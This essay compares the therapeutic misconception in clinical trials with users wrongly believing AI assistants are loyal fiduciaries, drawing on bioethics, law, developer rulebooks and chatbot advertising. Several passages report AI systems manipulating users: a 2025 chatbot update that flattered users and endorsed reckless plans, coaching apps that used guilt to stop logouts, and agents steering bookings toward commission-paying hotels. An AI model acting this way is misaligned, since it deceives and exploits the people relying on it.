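# Do people who delegate to AI mistake a product for a fiduciary? The parallel with the therapeutic misconception

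## The therapeutic misconception in clinical research

People now hand AI systems decisions that they once made themselves or took to a professional. Some of them may believe that the system acts for them alone, as a lawyer or trustee must, although a company sells it, shapes its behaviour and is still testing it. Whether people make this mistake is an open question, but a similar error is well studied in medicine. In what bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception, patients who join a clinical trial mistake the research for personal care.

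A clinical trial is an experiment on people that tests whether a treatment is safe or whether it works. Ordinary care is meant to help the patient being treated, whereas a trial is meant to produce knowledge that will help future patients, though the people enrolled may benefit too. The two are hard for patients to tell apart because trials run almost entirely in clinical settings. Wazaify, Khalil and Silverman (2009), in *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians*, point out that research staff monitor symptoms, prescribe drugs and give health advice much as a clinic would.

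### The interviews with psychiatric patients

In the early 1980s, the psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth and their colleague Charles Lidz studied informed consent in psychiatric research, asking whether patients understood what they were agreeing to. They interviewed patients in trials that assigned treatments at random, gave some people a placebo (a dummy drug) or no treatment, and told neither patients nor doctors who was taking what. They published the results in 1982. According to the summary in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007), many patients did not know what the design meant for them, and often they believed that someone had picked their medication because it was best for them personally.

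Ignorance of research methods explains only part of the therapeutic misconception. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report of a 2021 lecture by Appelbaum, recounts an interview with a 25-year-old, college-educated woman in a trial of two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. Without prompting, she described the three groups and said that assignment would be random and double blind. But when the interviewer asked how the staff would select her own medication, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She thought each subject would probably get the medication they needed. When the interviewer asked what "random" meant, she gave a good account of a lottery, wondered aloud whether the researchers were using one, and concluded that they were not.

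*Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (Horng and Grady, 2003) describes patients in a schizophrenia trial who understood that participants could be assigned to a placebo group but could not conceive of being assigned to it themselves, because they trusted the investigator to give them the best possible care. The central point of *False hopes and best data* (Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, 1987) is that people who understand randomization, blinding and placebos frequently still believe that they will receive the treatment most likely to help them. According to Psychiatric News, that paper found that of 88 participants in psychiatric research, 60% were unaware of the random assignment, 50% expected the staff to adjust their dose to their clinical needs, 44% did not recognise that they might get an inactive placebo, and 40% expected their needs to decide which group they joined.

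Some researchers objected that one should expect such confusion from psychiatric patients, but in 2004 Appelbaum and colleagues reported the misconception in trials for many kinds of conditions. It also occurs among people with broken bones. *Intramedullary nails versus distal locking plates for fracture of the distal femur*, a feasibility study of two ways of fixing a broken thighbone, includes an interview with a participant who was happy with the operation and explained that "they decided what they thought was best", although the study had assigned treatments at random. In Cairo, Wazaify and colleagues presented hypothetical trials to 15 people in hospital waiting rooms and judged that 11 of them wrongly expected individual care from a study. The proportion means little, because this was a tiny convenience sample and most of the participants were not facing a real trial, but their answers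 sound much like those of the American patients.

Researchers disagree about how common the error is. In *How not to test the prevalence of therapeutic misconception*, Appelbaum says that many studies find some degree of misconception at rates near or above 50%. He was answering Kim and colleagues, who argue that these rates are partly due to measurement error. Most of the early studies did rely on interviews or home-made questionnaires, and there was no validated scale until 2012.

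*Why Is Therapeutic Misconception So Prevalent? (2015)* attributes the misconception mainly to researchers and patients starting from different frames, rather than to poor disclosure or incompetent patients. It argues that researchers think about the trial in terms of scientific design, while patients interpret everything they hear as a response to their own illness. Researchers' language can reinforce the patients' frame. Appelbaum noted in his lecture that trials have had acronyms such as BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL, and that investigators are reluctant to use the word "experiment".

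### How a trial departs from ordinary care

Three standard features of trial design matter here, and each exists for a good scientific reason unrelated to the individual participant.

Randomization leaves the choice of treatment to chance. If doctors chose, they might steer their sicker patients towards the new drug, and the groups would then differ in more than the drug they took. In ordinary care, a doctor does choose the treatment, based on the patient's history, other medicines and wishes.

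Blinding keeps patients, and in a double-blind trial their doctors too, from knowing which treatment each person receives, because expectations influence how patients report symptoms and how doctors score them. In ordinary practice, a doctor needs to know this to interpret a side effect or decide what to try next. One person whom Wazaify and colleagues interviewed refused to believe that their doctor was blinded: "There's no way that my doctor doesn't know what I'm taking".

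A trial's protocol sets the dose, the schedule and the use of other medicines, so that the results all concern the same treatment. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) describes the traditional design of early cancer trials, in which a new drug is given to humans for the first time. Three patients receive the lowest dose. Investigators watch them for toxic effects over a set period, then give three new patients a higher dose, and continue until they suspect that the dose is doing harm. The approach is cautious, but if the tolerable dose turns out to be much higher than the starting one, many of the early patients will have received too little to affect their cancer. A doctor in a clinic might raise the dose of a patient who was not responding, but an investigator could not under the trial's design. Protocols may also require blood draws,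 biopsies or scans that the patient's care does not.

Some trials differ from ordinary care much more than others. As Horng and Grady note, a late-stage trial that compares a new drug with the standard one may feel, and largely be, the same as treatment. The difference is greatest in trials that use placebos or test how much of a drug people can tolerate.

### Henderson's definition and the dispute over "both"

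For twenty-five years researchers studied the misconception without agreeing on what it was. Lidz and Appelbaum, in *The therapeutic misconception*, define it as failing to appreciate that research and ordinary treatment have different imperatives, and so reading a therapeutic intent into research procedures. Others counted any inflated hope of benefit. Rates from surveys that used different definitions could not be compared.

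In September 2005 a group of scholars met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill to settle on a definition of the therapeutic misconception, which Henderson and colleagues then published. Under their definition, the misconception exists when people do not understand that "the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge", whether or not those enrolled may also benefit. The word "defining" leaves open whether a trial may have other purposes. The definition excludes overestimates of benefit because a person can overestimate the benefit and still understand the purpose.

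The group also drafted five dimensions of research that a participant should understand:

1. Scientific purpose: the trial is there to answer questions about safety and efficacy, for the sake of future patients.
2. Study procedures: some tests may serve only, or mainly, to generate knowledge and be unnecessary for the patient's care.
3. Uncertainty: researchers often know less about the risks and benefits of the treatment under study than doctors know about standard ones.
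4. Adherence to protocol: a strict plan typically governs dose, scheduling and other drugs, more strictly than in ordinary care.
5. Clinician as investigator: the doctor in a trial is also studying whether the treatment is safe and whether it works.

Henderson and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the agreement. They considered a questionnaire item on the purpose of a study with three answers: only to help the patients enrolled, to help both them and future patients, or only to help future patients. Everyone agreed that the first answer was wrong, but they could not agree on which of the other two was right.

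Those who insisted on "only future patients" held that a trial is not treatment. Participants may get good care and may even benefit from the drug, but these are consequences of the trial, and "both" mixes up consequences with purpose. Defenders of "both" answered that helping participants can be a legitimate additional purpose, because an experimental drug can be a reasonable thing to offer someone even when giving it is also a way of learning about the drug. Their position may come from a moral worry, since some ask how doctors can justify exposing patients to the risk if helping them is no part of the purpose.

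Patients seem to hold both beliefs at once, in a stronger form than the defenders of "both" had in mind. In *Clinical features of Parkinson's disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception*, Reijula, Pietilä and colleagues (2017) surveyed members of the Finnish Parkinson Association and received 681 usable replies (a 34% response rate). Of those who answered, 94% agreed that the essential goal of trials is to find better treatment for future patients. Yet 78% did not reject the statement that trials usually aim *primarily* at finding the best medication for the participants. At least 475 of the 681 must have done both. Reijula and colleagues treat the 78% as people who believed the statement, but that figure includes everyone who ticked "cannot say". Only about one patient in five clearly rejected the idea, though it is hard to say how many of the rest had a false belief and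 how many had never had a reason to rank the two goals.

### Misconception, misestimation and optimism

Horng and Grady used three invented patients to distinguish the therapeutic misconception from two similar states of mind. Mark, Susan and Thomas all have advanced colon cancer and want to join the same early trial, whose purpose is to find the highest dose of a drug that people can tolerate. The investigator estimates the chance of benefit at 5%.

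Mark has the therapeutic misconception because he thinks that the trial will measure how well the drug shrinks his tumour and that the research doctors have his best interests in mind. He also puts his chance of benefit at 30% or more, which is a separate mistake. Susan states the trial's purpose correctly and has even considered that her dose might be too low to work or high enough to make her very ill. But she calls the trial low-risk and puts her chance of benefit at around 30%. Horng and Grady call this kind of error about the odds therapeutic misestimation. Thomas understands both the purpose and the odds and hopes to be among the 5% who benefit, which is therapeutic optimism.

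Their verdicts depend on what each person needs to know to decide. They consider the misconception rarely tolerable because Mark is deciding about something other than the actual trial. Misestimation is sometimes tolerable, depending on how large the error is and how much the outcome matters to the person. Their example is a cellist who believes that a drug carries a 10% risk of hearing loss when the true risk is 90%. They say hope is always tolerable.

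Misestimation also depends on facts that change. Heynemann and colleagues collect response rates, measured on scans, from early cancer trials under a US National Cancer Institute programme. The rates were 4.2% for 1974–1982, 10.6% for 1991–2002 and 12.2% for 2000–2019. Susan's estimate of 30% would be closer to the latest figure than to the investigator's 5%, though patients whose tumours shrink do not always live longer or better. Mark's error would not change, because the purpose of his trial does not depend on the odds.

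Not everyone accepts this classification. Some writers treat misestimation as one form of the misconception, and Jansen argues that "therapeutic optimism" covers two things, one benign and one potentially worrisome. In Heynemann and colleagues' terms, a generally hopeful temperament is reasonable, while "unrealistic optimism" is a bias about a particular event and can distort a decision. Thomas's hope would be benign only if it comes from his temperament.

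### Whether the error spoils consent when nobody is harmed

Informed consent rests on respect for people's own decisions, and it requires understanding. Mark may be competent and under no pressure, and the consent form may be accurate. On Horng and Grady's account, his decision is still defective because he is agreeing to something other than what the researchers are offering.

This argument would still apply if Mark's tumour shrank. Henderson and colleagues hold that even participants who benefit may have been wronged if they lacked information essential to their decision, and they call such wrongs "dignitary injuries". Appelbaum said in his lecture that people get angry when they learn that they received a placebo or that their treatment was chosen at random, and that some have sued, claiming that researchers deceived them.

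Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe, who both later signed the Chapel Hill definition, raised doubts in 2006. They questioned the assumption that joining a trial puts patients at a disadvantage compared with ordinary care, an assumption that had given the misconception much of its alarm. If the care in a trial is about as good as the care outside it, a patient who confuses the two may lose little by the confusion. Appelbaum and Lidz defended their position in the same journal that year. Horng and Grady had already made some room for this reply. They would put up with a misconception, once efforts to correct it had failed, where the trial closely resembles ordinary care or offers a high prospect of personal benefit. (Heynemann and colleagues report them as holding that the misconception is always problematic, which is stricter than what they wrote.)

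In *Problems with the Consensus Definition of the Therapeutic Misconception*, Wendler (2013) concluded that the misconception is a much less significant concern than people commonly think, and that focusing on it is more likely to undermine consent than to promote it. *Why we should continue to worry about the therapeutic misconception* (2013), a commentary disputing his view, rests on the claim that the chief aim of research gives the other elements of consent their meaning.

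The main question is whether a patient who knows everything that will happen to her in a trial also needs to know why. Suppose a woman knows the odds, the side effects, the extra blood draws and the chance of a placebo, but believes that the doctors are running the whole trial for her sake. She has most of the facts, but a consent form cannot list everything, and she will guess the rest from what she believes about the trial's purpose. She will expect the staff to raise her dose if she does badly, and to take her out of the trial as soon as something better comes along. Wendler's side has the stronger case where the form covers nearly all that matters. The commentary's claim looks right where much depends on what the staff will do in situations the form leaves out, because a false belief about purpose then leads to false beliefs about conduct.

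### Does a physician-investigator owe a subject loyalty?

Mark expects the research doctors to act as fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or a trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests before their own. Their core obligation is the duty of loyalty, which forbids them to enrich themselves at the other person's expense or hide a conflict of interest. The principal is the person on whose behalf someone else decides, such as a lawyer's client or a person who delegates a decision to AI. Many writers on medical ethics treat the ordinary doctor as a fiduciary towards the patient, but they disagree about what happens to that duty when the doctor is also running an experiment.

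Hellman and Hellman argued that a doctor owes each patient her best judgement about what will help, and that a randomized trial requires her to set that judgement aside because it assigns treatment by chance. They held that she has the same duty when she acts as an investigator.

One reply, which Hellman and Hellman foresaw and *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* lays out, is that patients have rights against their doctors but can consent to waive them. Since the early 1970s American courts have recognised that a competent patient may choose among treatments or refuse them all. The same freedom covers joining a study that puts science before the patient's interests, and a right that has been waived is not violated. But this argument requires that patients understand they are taking part in research. The woman who hoped that her drug would not be chosen by chance had signed up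 for a randomized trial, but it is doubtful that she had waived anything. The consent reply is therefore weakest for patients who have the misconception.

Another reply tries to keep the doctor's loyalty intact. If the expert community is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a state called clinical equipoise, then assigning treatment by chance denies no patient a treatment known to be superior. Miller and Howard Brody rejected this argument. They held that research and care are different activities with different ethics, and that investigators owe their subjects protection from exploitation and excessive risk but not a doctor's undivided loyalty. They argued that ethicists who ask for that loyalty are repeating the therapeutic misconception themselves.

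The conflict of interest exists whichever side is right. In ordinary care the interests of doctor and patient converge, as *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* puts it, but a researcher's interest in valid data can conflict with the duty to protect participants. Concern for patients can also interfere with research. Henderson and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of oncologists gave the main societal purpose of research as ensuring state-of-the-art therapy for participants. Heynemann and colleagues describe an audit at one US centre of requests to admit patients who did not meet the entry criteria for early trials. By far the most common reason doctors gave was to let the patient benefit from treatment, so they were acting as loyal fiduciaries in a way that somewhat compromised the science.

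The evidence is mixed on whether patients are more likely to confuse the roles of physician and researcher when one doctor plays both. *Therapeutic misconceptions*, an article for surgical and anaesthetic teams, states that the error is more likely when the person who obtains consent is both the treating physician and the investigator. But Wazaify and colleagues mention a study in which patients recruited by their own physicians were no more likely than others to have the misconception.

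## What a delegation misconception about AI would be

The AI counterpart of the therapeutic misconception would be a systematic false belief that an AI system is a finished service acting only for the person who delegates to it. "Delegation misconception" is a working label for this error and does not seem to be an established term.

The misconception would consist of two false beliefs. The one about loyalty is that the system serves only the user's interests. The one about testing is that the system is a settled, proven product, when its developer (the company that trains it and controls how it behaves) is still finding out what it does and changing it. A person can hold one without the other. She might know that her chatbot is experimental and still think it serves only her interests, or know that it earns commissions for its maker and still believe its engineers finished testing it before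 she signed up.

Others have described much of this error without the name. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, lists common misconceptions about AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. One is "An AI agent is my Agent", where the capital letter marks the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf and owes them loyalty. Another is that an AI agent is more loyal than a human, which sounds plausible because software has no self-interest. Cheong, Hua and colleagues make a similar argument in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* and state that "users assume the agent will act in their interest". They did not measure this but present it as a natural result of how much people delegate to agents.

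### Five things a user would need to understand

Henderson and colleagues suggested true-or-false items for testing whether trial participants understand research, such as the false statement "Every procedure in the study is designed only to help the patients in it". The table applies their five dimensions to an ordinary consumer AI assistant, with one item for each.

| Dimension of a trial | Counterpart for an AI system | Item | Answer |
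|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific purpose | Whom the developer built the product to serve | "The company built this assistant only to benefit the people who use it." | False |
| Study procedures | Which behaviours exist for the developer's reasons | "The assistant may do some things because they help the company, even if they do nothing for me." | True |
| Uncertainty | How little anyone knows about the product | "Before releasing the assistant, the company found out how it would behave in situations like mine." | False |
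| Adherence to protocol | Whose rules the system follows | "If my instructions conflict with the company's rules, the assistant will follow mine." | False |
| Clinician as investigator | The system's double role as adviser and object of testing | "While the assistant advises me, the company may be using our conversation to study and change it." | True |

The correct answer is true for some items and false for others, so that someone who agrees with everything gets a middling score.

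The item on purpose depends on the word "only". The Chapel Hill group could not agree whether a trial may also aim to help the people enrolled in it. The question is easier to settle for a commercial product, because a company can sincerely want to help its users and also want their money. The error is to believe that helping users is the only purpose.

A participant in a trial can see the extra blood draw that serves only the research, but the equivalent in an AI product may look like ordinary helpfulness or concern. LawZero's *Are you the customer, or the product?* mentions a study of AI coaching apps, some of which used guilt or exaggerated affection to discourage people from logging out, because the company's dashboard counts a longer session as a success. A user could easily take such messages as concern for her welfare.

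As for uncertainty, Cheong and colleagues collect evidence that an agent that completes a task on one run may fail at it on the next. The same coding task can use up to thirty times as many tokens (the units of text by which developers often charge) on one run as on another. They also note that AI agents have no professional standard to meet. Licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes have established over decades what a competent surgeon does, whereas AI benchmarks rank models against one another without defining acceptable conduct. The table's uncertainty item refers to this lack of knowledge and does not imply that the product is bad.

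A developer's instructions to its model take priority over the user's, much as a protocol binds an investigator. But some of those instructions are meant to protect other people. A human agent must also refuse to help a client commit fraud, and *Agents Aren't Agents* borrows the phrase "AI henchmen" for systems that would obey their users in everything. Someone who gets the item on rules wrong has misunderstood who is in charge, but whether that matters to her depends on the rule.

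The double role works differently with AI. In a trial, the doctor is the investigator and tests a drug, whereas an AI company is the investigator and tests the adviser itself. LawZero describes how the developer of a major consumer chatbot had to withdraw an update in 2025 because the chatbot had become much more flattering and approved reckless plans in a warm and confident tone. Users' own approval had helped cause this, because the training gave too much weight to signals of what they liked in the moment. People who asked for advice in that period got it from a version that the company later judged unfit.

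### Four conditions

Not every wrong answer to these items would be a delegation misconception. Four conditions narrow the idea down.

The belief has to concern aims, not competence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes competence trust, or trust that an assistant has the skills for its task, from alignment trust, or trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. The false belief about loyalty is a mistake in alignment trust. The false belief about testing fits less neatly, because "proven" sounds like a claim about performance, but the mistake is about what the company is doing. A user may know that a model answers one question in ten incorrectly and still not realise that the company may soon replace it with a model that makes different mistakes.

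The belief also has to be false. The relevant interests are those that could affect what the system does on the user's behalf, such as a commission that can influence which hotel an agent books. A baker's interest in the price, which the customer can see, doesn't count. Taken literally, "solely" would include it, and the belief would then be false of nearly everything on sale, because sellers want to be paid.

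The law complicates this condition. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, holds that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty, but Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that the way a system presents itself can create one, and that the company deploying the system would be responsible for it. Whether a company has this duty is also separate from how it behaves, since a trustee who steals still owes loyalty and a company with no such duty may treat its users well. A questionnaire should therefore ask separately whether people think the company is legally required to put them first and whether they think it does so.

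For there to be a delegation misconception, users' errors have to run mostly in one direction. Some people presumably think that chatbots exist to spy on them and never serve their interests. If they were as common as people with the opposite belief, the public would be badly informed about AI but would have no particular misconception. In medicine, the errors lean towards mistaking research for personal care. Showing such a lean requires a sample of users, because one interview can only show that one person has a false belief.

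Lastly, the belief has to change what people delegate, including how closely they check the result. If a woman learns that her booking agent takes commissions and goes on using it exactly as before, her earlier belief was false, but her decision did not depend on it. The Chapel Hill definition has no such condition, so a patient who misunderstands the purpose of a trial has the misconception even if she would have enrolled anyway. The condition makes the AI version harder to establish, but without it a survey could easily produce an alarming percentage from the many vague beliefs about software that people have never acted on. The drawback is that it leaves out anyone who would have made the same choice but still feels wronged at not having been told.

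### Errors that look similar

Susan, one of Horng and Grady's invented patients, understood the purpose of her trial but overestimated her chance of benefit. Similarly, a user might overtrust a chatbot's accuracy, for example by thinking its tax advice is almost always right when it is often wrong. Better figures on the chatbot's performance would correct this mistake, but they wouldn't help someone who thinks a chatbot recommends a tax product because it is best for her, when the seller has paid for the recommendation.

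Treating software as a person is also a separate mistake, though it may lead to the false belief about loyalty. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) describes users of AI companions who take the system's changing responses as evidence that a partner understands and cares about them, when the responses change because the system has accumulated more context. People naturally assume that a partner who cares is on their side. But someone could think of a chatbot as a person and still suspect its motives, as people often do with human salesmen. People can also make the mistake about loyalty while thinking of the system purely as a machine. The idea that AI is more loyal than humans because it has no self-interest depends on that view.

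Thomas, who knew the odds and hoped anyway, also has a counterpart in delegation. Investors routinely hand money to managers whose priorities differ from their own, and a busy person may let an agent book her hotel while knowing about the commission. Such knowing deference might be unwise, but she is not mistaken about whom the agent serves.

### Two precedents

In *AI and Trust*, a 2023 talk posted on his blog, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier predicted a closely related error. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a person's character and intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and institutions will behave predictably because laws and technology constrain them. You rely on the first when you ask a friend to take a package across town, and on the second when you pay the post office to do it. Schneier thinks people often confuse the two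 and treat companies as friends when they are services.

He expects the confusion to be worse with AI because people talk to these systems in ordinary language and tend to assume that things are the same inside as they appear. He calls today's online services "double agents" because they appear to work for their users while secretly working for their corporate owners. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user cannot tell whether the hotel is the best deal or the AI company got a kickback. He calls this "hidden exploitation" and lists it apart from other ways that trust in AI can fail, such as believing that a system knows more than it does, so the error he has in mind is about aims.

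Schneier argues from how people treat companies and gives no data about users of AI. Mistaking an assistant for a friend also differs from mistaking it for a fiduciary. Few people think of their accountant as a friend. They rely on her because the law and her profession would punish her for cheating them, which is social trust in Schneier's sense. Someone could therefore see an assistant as a service and still wrongly suppose that similar rules govern it. Schneier wants governments to regulate the companies that control AI and give them fiduciary responsibilities, which would bring that supposition closer to the truth.

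Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, applied the term "therapeutic misconception" itself to mental-health chatbots. Their invented patient, Jane, travels about two hours a week to see a therapist until she loses her job. The therapist suggests a chatbot that costs $10 a month and will track her mood, offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and send an alert if she gets worse. Jane improves and tells the chatbot things she never told the therapist. When she later becomes anxious and has suicidal thoughts, it responds with exercises, reading material and hotline numbers, and she is disappointed that it cannot give her the care she needs.

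Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon classify this as a therapeutic misconception, but it is mostly a mistake about ability. They describe users who underestimate the technology's limits and overestimate its ability to give therapeutic support. Jane therefore seems more like Susan than like Mark, who thought that his research doctors had his best interests in mind. Jane's story also involves no research that she could confuse with care.

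Some of what they write does concern aims. They observe that a chatbot like Jane's might be provided for reasons that have little to do with her needs, such as cutting costs or letting therapists monitor more patients and earn more. They worry that users who trust these products could overlook a company's interest in selling their data or training other algorithms on it. They also warn that users may expect a therapist's confidentiality from companies that are not bound by it. They come closest to the original meaning in their plain-language article for The Conversation, where they suggest that users may infer that the chatbot's purpose is to provide real therapeutic care.

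Jane's case shows how such an error might arise but is not evidence that it does. The paper's most concrete observation about real users comes from a study of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot. Participants felt that Woebot was "a real person that showed concern", although it had reminded them that it was not one. Under the distinctions above, this is evidence that they treated software as a person, but not of what they believed about the company's interests.

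### Trying the definition on cases

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, imagine a travel agent program that books a more expensive hotel belonging to an affiliate and does not tell the user about cheaper, better-reviewed ones. If the user did not compare prices because she thought the agent was choosing for her alone, she had a false belief about loyalty that changed what she delegated. The belief would be false even if the affiliate's hotel happened to be the best one. If she had only thought that the agent was good at finding bargains, her mistake would be about competence. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that online shopping agents can have unintended effects because computer scientists have paid too little attention to the legal ideas of loyalty and disclosure.

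Real products are harder to judge than the imaginary hotel agent. According to a brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon does not tell users of its Alexa for Shopping agent how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. They infer that Amazon has an incentive to steer customers, but they do not show that the agent does so. Until we know whether it does, we can't easily say how wrong a trusting customer is.

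A user may distrust a company but trust its chatbot. A patient who distrusts a hospital can still rightly trust her own doctor, who has a conscience, a licence and a career apart from the hospital, but a chatbot has no such independence from its provider. Cheong and colleagues point out that the provider shapes the system's reasoning through training and filtering, as well as instructing it from outside. The user has the misconception if she thinks that the company would willingly exploit her but the chatbot never would, but not if she merely thinks that the chatbot gives accurate answers. A survey with questions only about the company would miss this misconception.

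*A model run on one's own computer.* Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. If the user runs one without an internet connection, the developer cannot read her conversations, sell advertising space in the answers or change the model overnight. The table's item about studying her conversations would then be false, so the correct answers to the table's items depend on the product. Her belief that the system serves her alone is much closer to the truth, but it may not be entirely true, because the model keeps whatever preferences the developer trained into it. She could also be wrong about testing, because a model can stop changing without having been proven.

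*A firm with a negotiated contract.* Suppose a law firm buys an AI system under terms that forbid the supplier to train on the firm's data and require notice before any change of model. If the supplier keeps to the contract, the partners are correct in believing that it won't train on their data or change the model without telling them. They got these terms by bargaining, which consumers can rarely do. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that contracts can also reduce an agent's duties, and that users of dominant platforms accept such terms without real bargaining power. The firm's own employees may know nothing about the contract and assume far more than it promises.

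The firm's customers are in a different position. *Agents Aren't Agents* considers a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight for under $300. She may well get the flight she wants, but legally she is at best a third party dealing with the airline's agent. If she thinks the agent is hers, she has mistaken the airline's representative for her own.

A user who knows of the conflict and delegates anyway has no misconception, provided that she applies the knowledge to her own case. The woman in Appelbaum's interview could explain random assignment without applying it to her own medication. Similarly, a user might say that of course these apps take commissions and still assume that the recommendations she gets are honest. She would seem well informed if a researcher asked only about AI companies in general, so the researcher would need to ask about the last thing the system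 recommended to her. A user may also delegate without accepting the conflict of interest, because she has no way around it. Schneier expects that people will sometimes have to entrust themselves to AI systems because they lack an alternative.

### Where the parallel fails

Trials give up some individual care by design, but a developer's interests often match the user's, because people who get useful answers come back and pay. A user who believes that an assistant is trying to help her will therefore be right much of the time, so her error is weaker than Mark's.

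The company's interests and the user's do sometimes diverge. Erickson argues that admitting uncertainty, telling users that they are mistaken or warning them about a harmful habit could reduce engagement and even satisfaction in the short run. The flattering chatbot of 2025 is a good example because its users liked what they were getting. But a trial's protocol states in advance where the trial departs from ordinary care, whereas the user of an assistant gets no list of where the company's interests differ from hers. This makes her error more excusable, but also harder to correct. The error is also harder to measure, because researchers can look up the purpose of a trial but have to argue about the purpose of a product.

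Most patients also know from experience what it is like when a doctor treats them for their own sake, and the therapeutic misconception consists of mistaking research for that familiar kind of care. No established kind of AI system is legally required to put its users first, so nobody can mistake a commercial assistant for one. Users who expect loyalty must have got that expectation from somewhere else, perhaps from the human professionals whose work the system imitates. Others may think of the assistant as they think of a search engine and expect no loyalty. Many may have no opinion until a researcher asks, like the members of the Finnish Parkinson Association who ticked "cannot say". Of the cases so far, Jane's is the closest to the medical one, because she had a therapist to compare the chatbot with.

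The last difference is that users give instructions, while patients in trials do not. A user can set a goal, reject the result and try again, which gives her some reason to think the system is working for her. Companies encourage this belief. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of an agent, which told users "you're always in control" because ChatGPT would ask permission before taking important actions and they could interrupt it at any point. Data & Society replies that overseeing an agent is neither easy nor natural.

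An agent can follow a user's instructions exactly without being loyal to her. If she asks for a hotel near the station for under $200, the agent may have perhaps a dozen to choose from and can pick the one that pays a commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that she may never see the options it passed over. Requiring the agent to ask her permission does not help much, because the booking she approves would meet every condition she set.

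## Whose interests AI systems serve, according to documents, law and model tests

A user who believes an assistant is loyal to her is mistaken only if the assistant also serves someone else. Some of the evidence on this is public, because the leading developers publish the rules they train their models to follow.

### How developers rank instructions

An AI assistant usually takes instructions from three parties. The developer sets general rules. A business that builds a product on the model, such as an airline with a booking chatbot, writes a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see. The user then types a request.

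In its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then businesses' instructions, then users'. In the December 2025 version, a few of OpenAI's rules hold whatever anyone says, and neither businesses nor users can override its other firm rules. Defaults, such as the tone of an answer, rank last, and a user can change them just by asking. OpenAI also tells its models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own, and not to steer users by manipulating them or leaving out relevant facts.

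Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar but looser order. Claude should generally give most trust to Anthropic, then to the business, then to the user. Anthropic compares the business to an employer whose reasonable instructions a new employee follows without asking for reasons. The business may limit what Claude does, but may not turn Claude against users. Whatever the business wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude may weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm its own conduct could do to Anthropic, but should otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people.

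Both companies therefore promise users a minimum of honest treatment, but neither promises them priority over the business that deployed the assistant. An airline's chatbot can discuss only the airline's own flights without breaking a rule in either document, though a human travel agent who owed the traveller loyalty could hardly do the same. A user is right to think that the assistant is not supposed to deceive her, but she is mistaken if she thinks it is supposed to put her first.

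These documents state what the companies intend. The companies wrote them and can rewrite them, and a model may not behave as its developer intended.

### What developers gain from their users

Developers have reasons to depart from their users' interests, though some departures happen without any commercial motive. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, identifies two sources of these departures. One is a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. People tend to reward agreement, so the model learns to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, a habit called sycophancy. A charity that trained its model this way would have the same problem. The other source is a business model that depends on users' attention, which gives the company a further reason to keep them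 talking.

Lange sorts the measurements a company might optimise by how far they conflict with loyalty. Signals that track whether users benefited create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect stand-in for users' interests, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings mislead but keeps using them because fixing the problem would reduce engagement. Optimising for retention or revenue creates a conflict of interest from the start. By this standard, the 2025 update that made a chatbot flatter users looks more like incompetence than disloyalty, since the developer withdrew it once the problem was clear.

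Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that a platform's owner has to weigh quick profits from advertising against the users it might lose. Subscribers who can cancel have more hold over the company than people who use a free service that somebody else pays for. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, mention reports that ChatGPT's advertising was earning about $100 million a year, on an annualized basis, within six weeks of the ads' launch.

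### How advertising in ChatGPT works

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 to logged-in adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day. By August, the company had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

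OpenAI chooses an ad by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI labels ads as sponsored and separates them from the answer. It keeps them away from topics such as health and politics, and gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks. Most important for loyalty, it promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

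If that promise holds, a user is right to believe that no advertiser has shaped her answer. She would still be wrong to think that the conversation serves only her, because OpenAI also uses what she types to help choose which ad to show beside the answer.

Other companies set different limits on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares official documentation and finds a common, cautious pattern of labelled, separate ads. But Google says ads may appear above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results. Meta says it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the ads they see across its platforms. A person could therefore get an ad-free answer from Meta's assistant and, days later, see an ad in another app based on that conversation.

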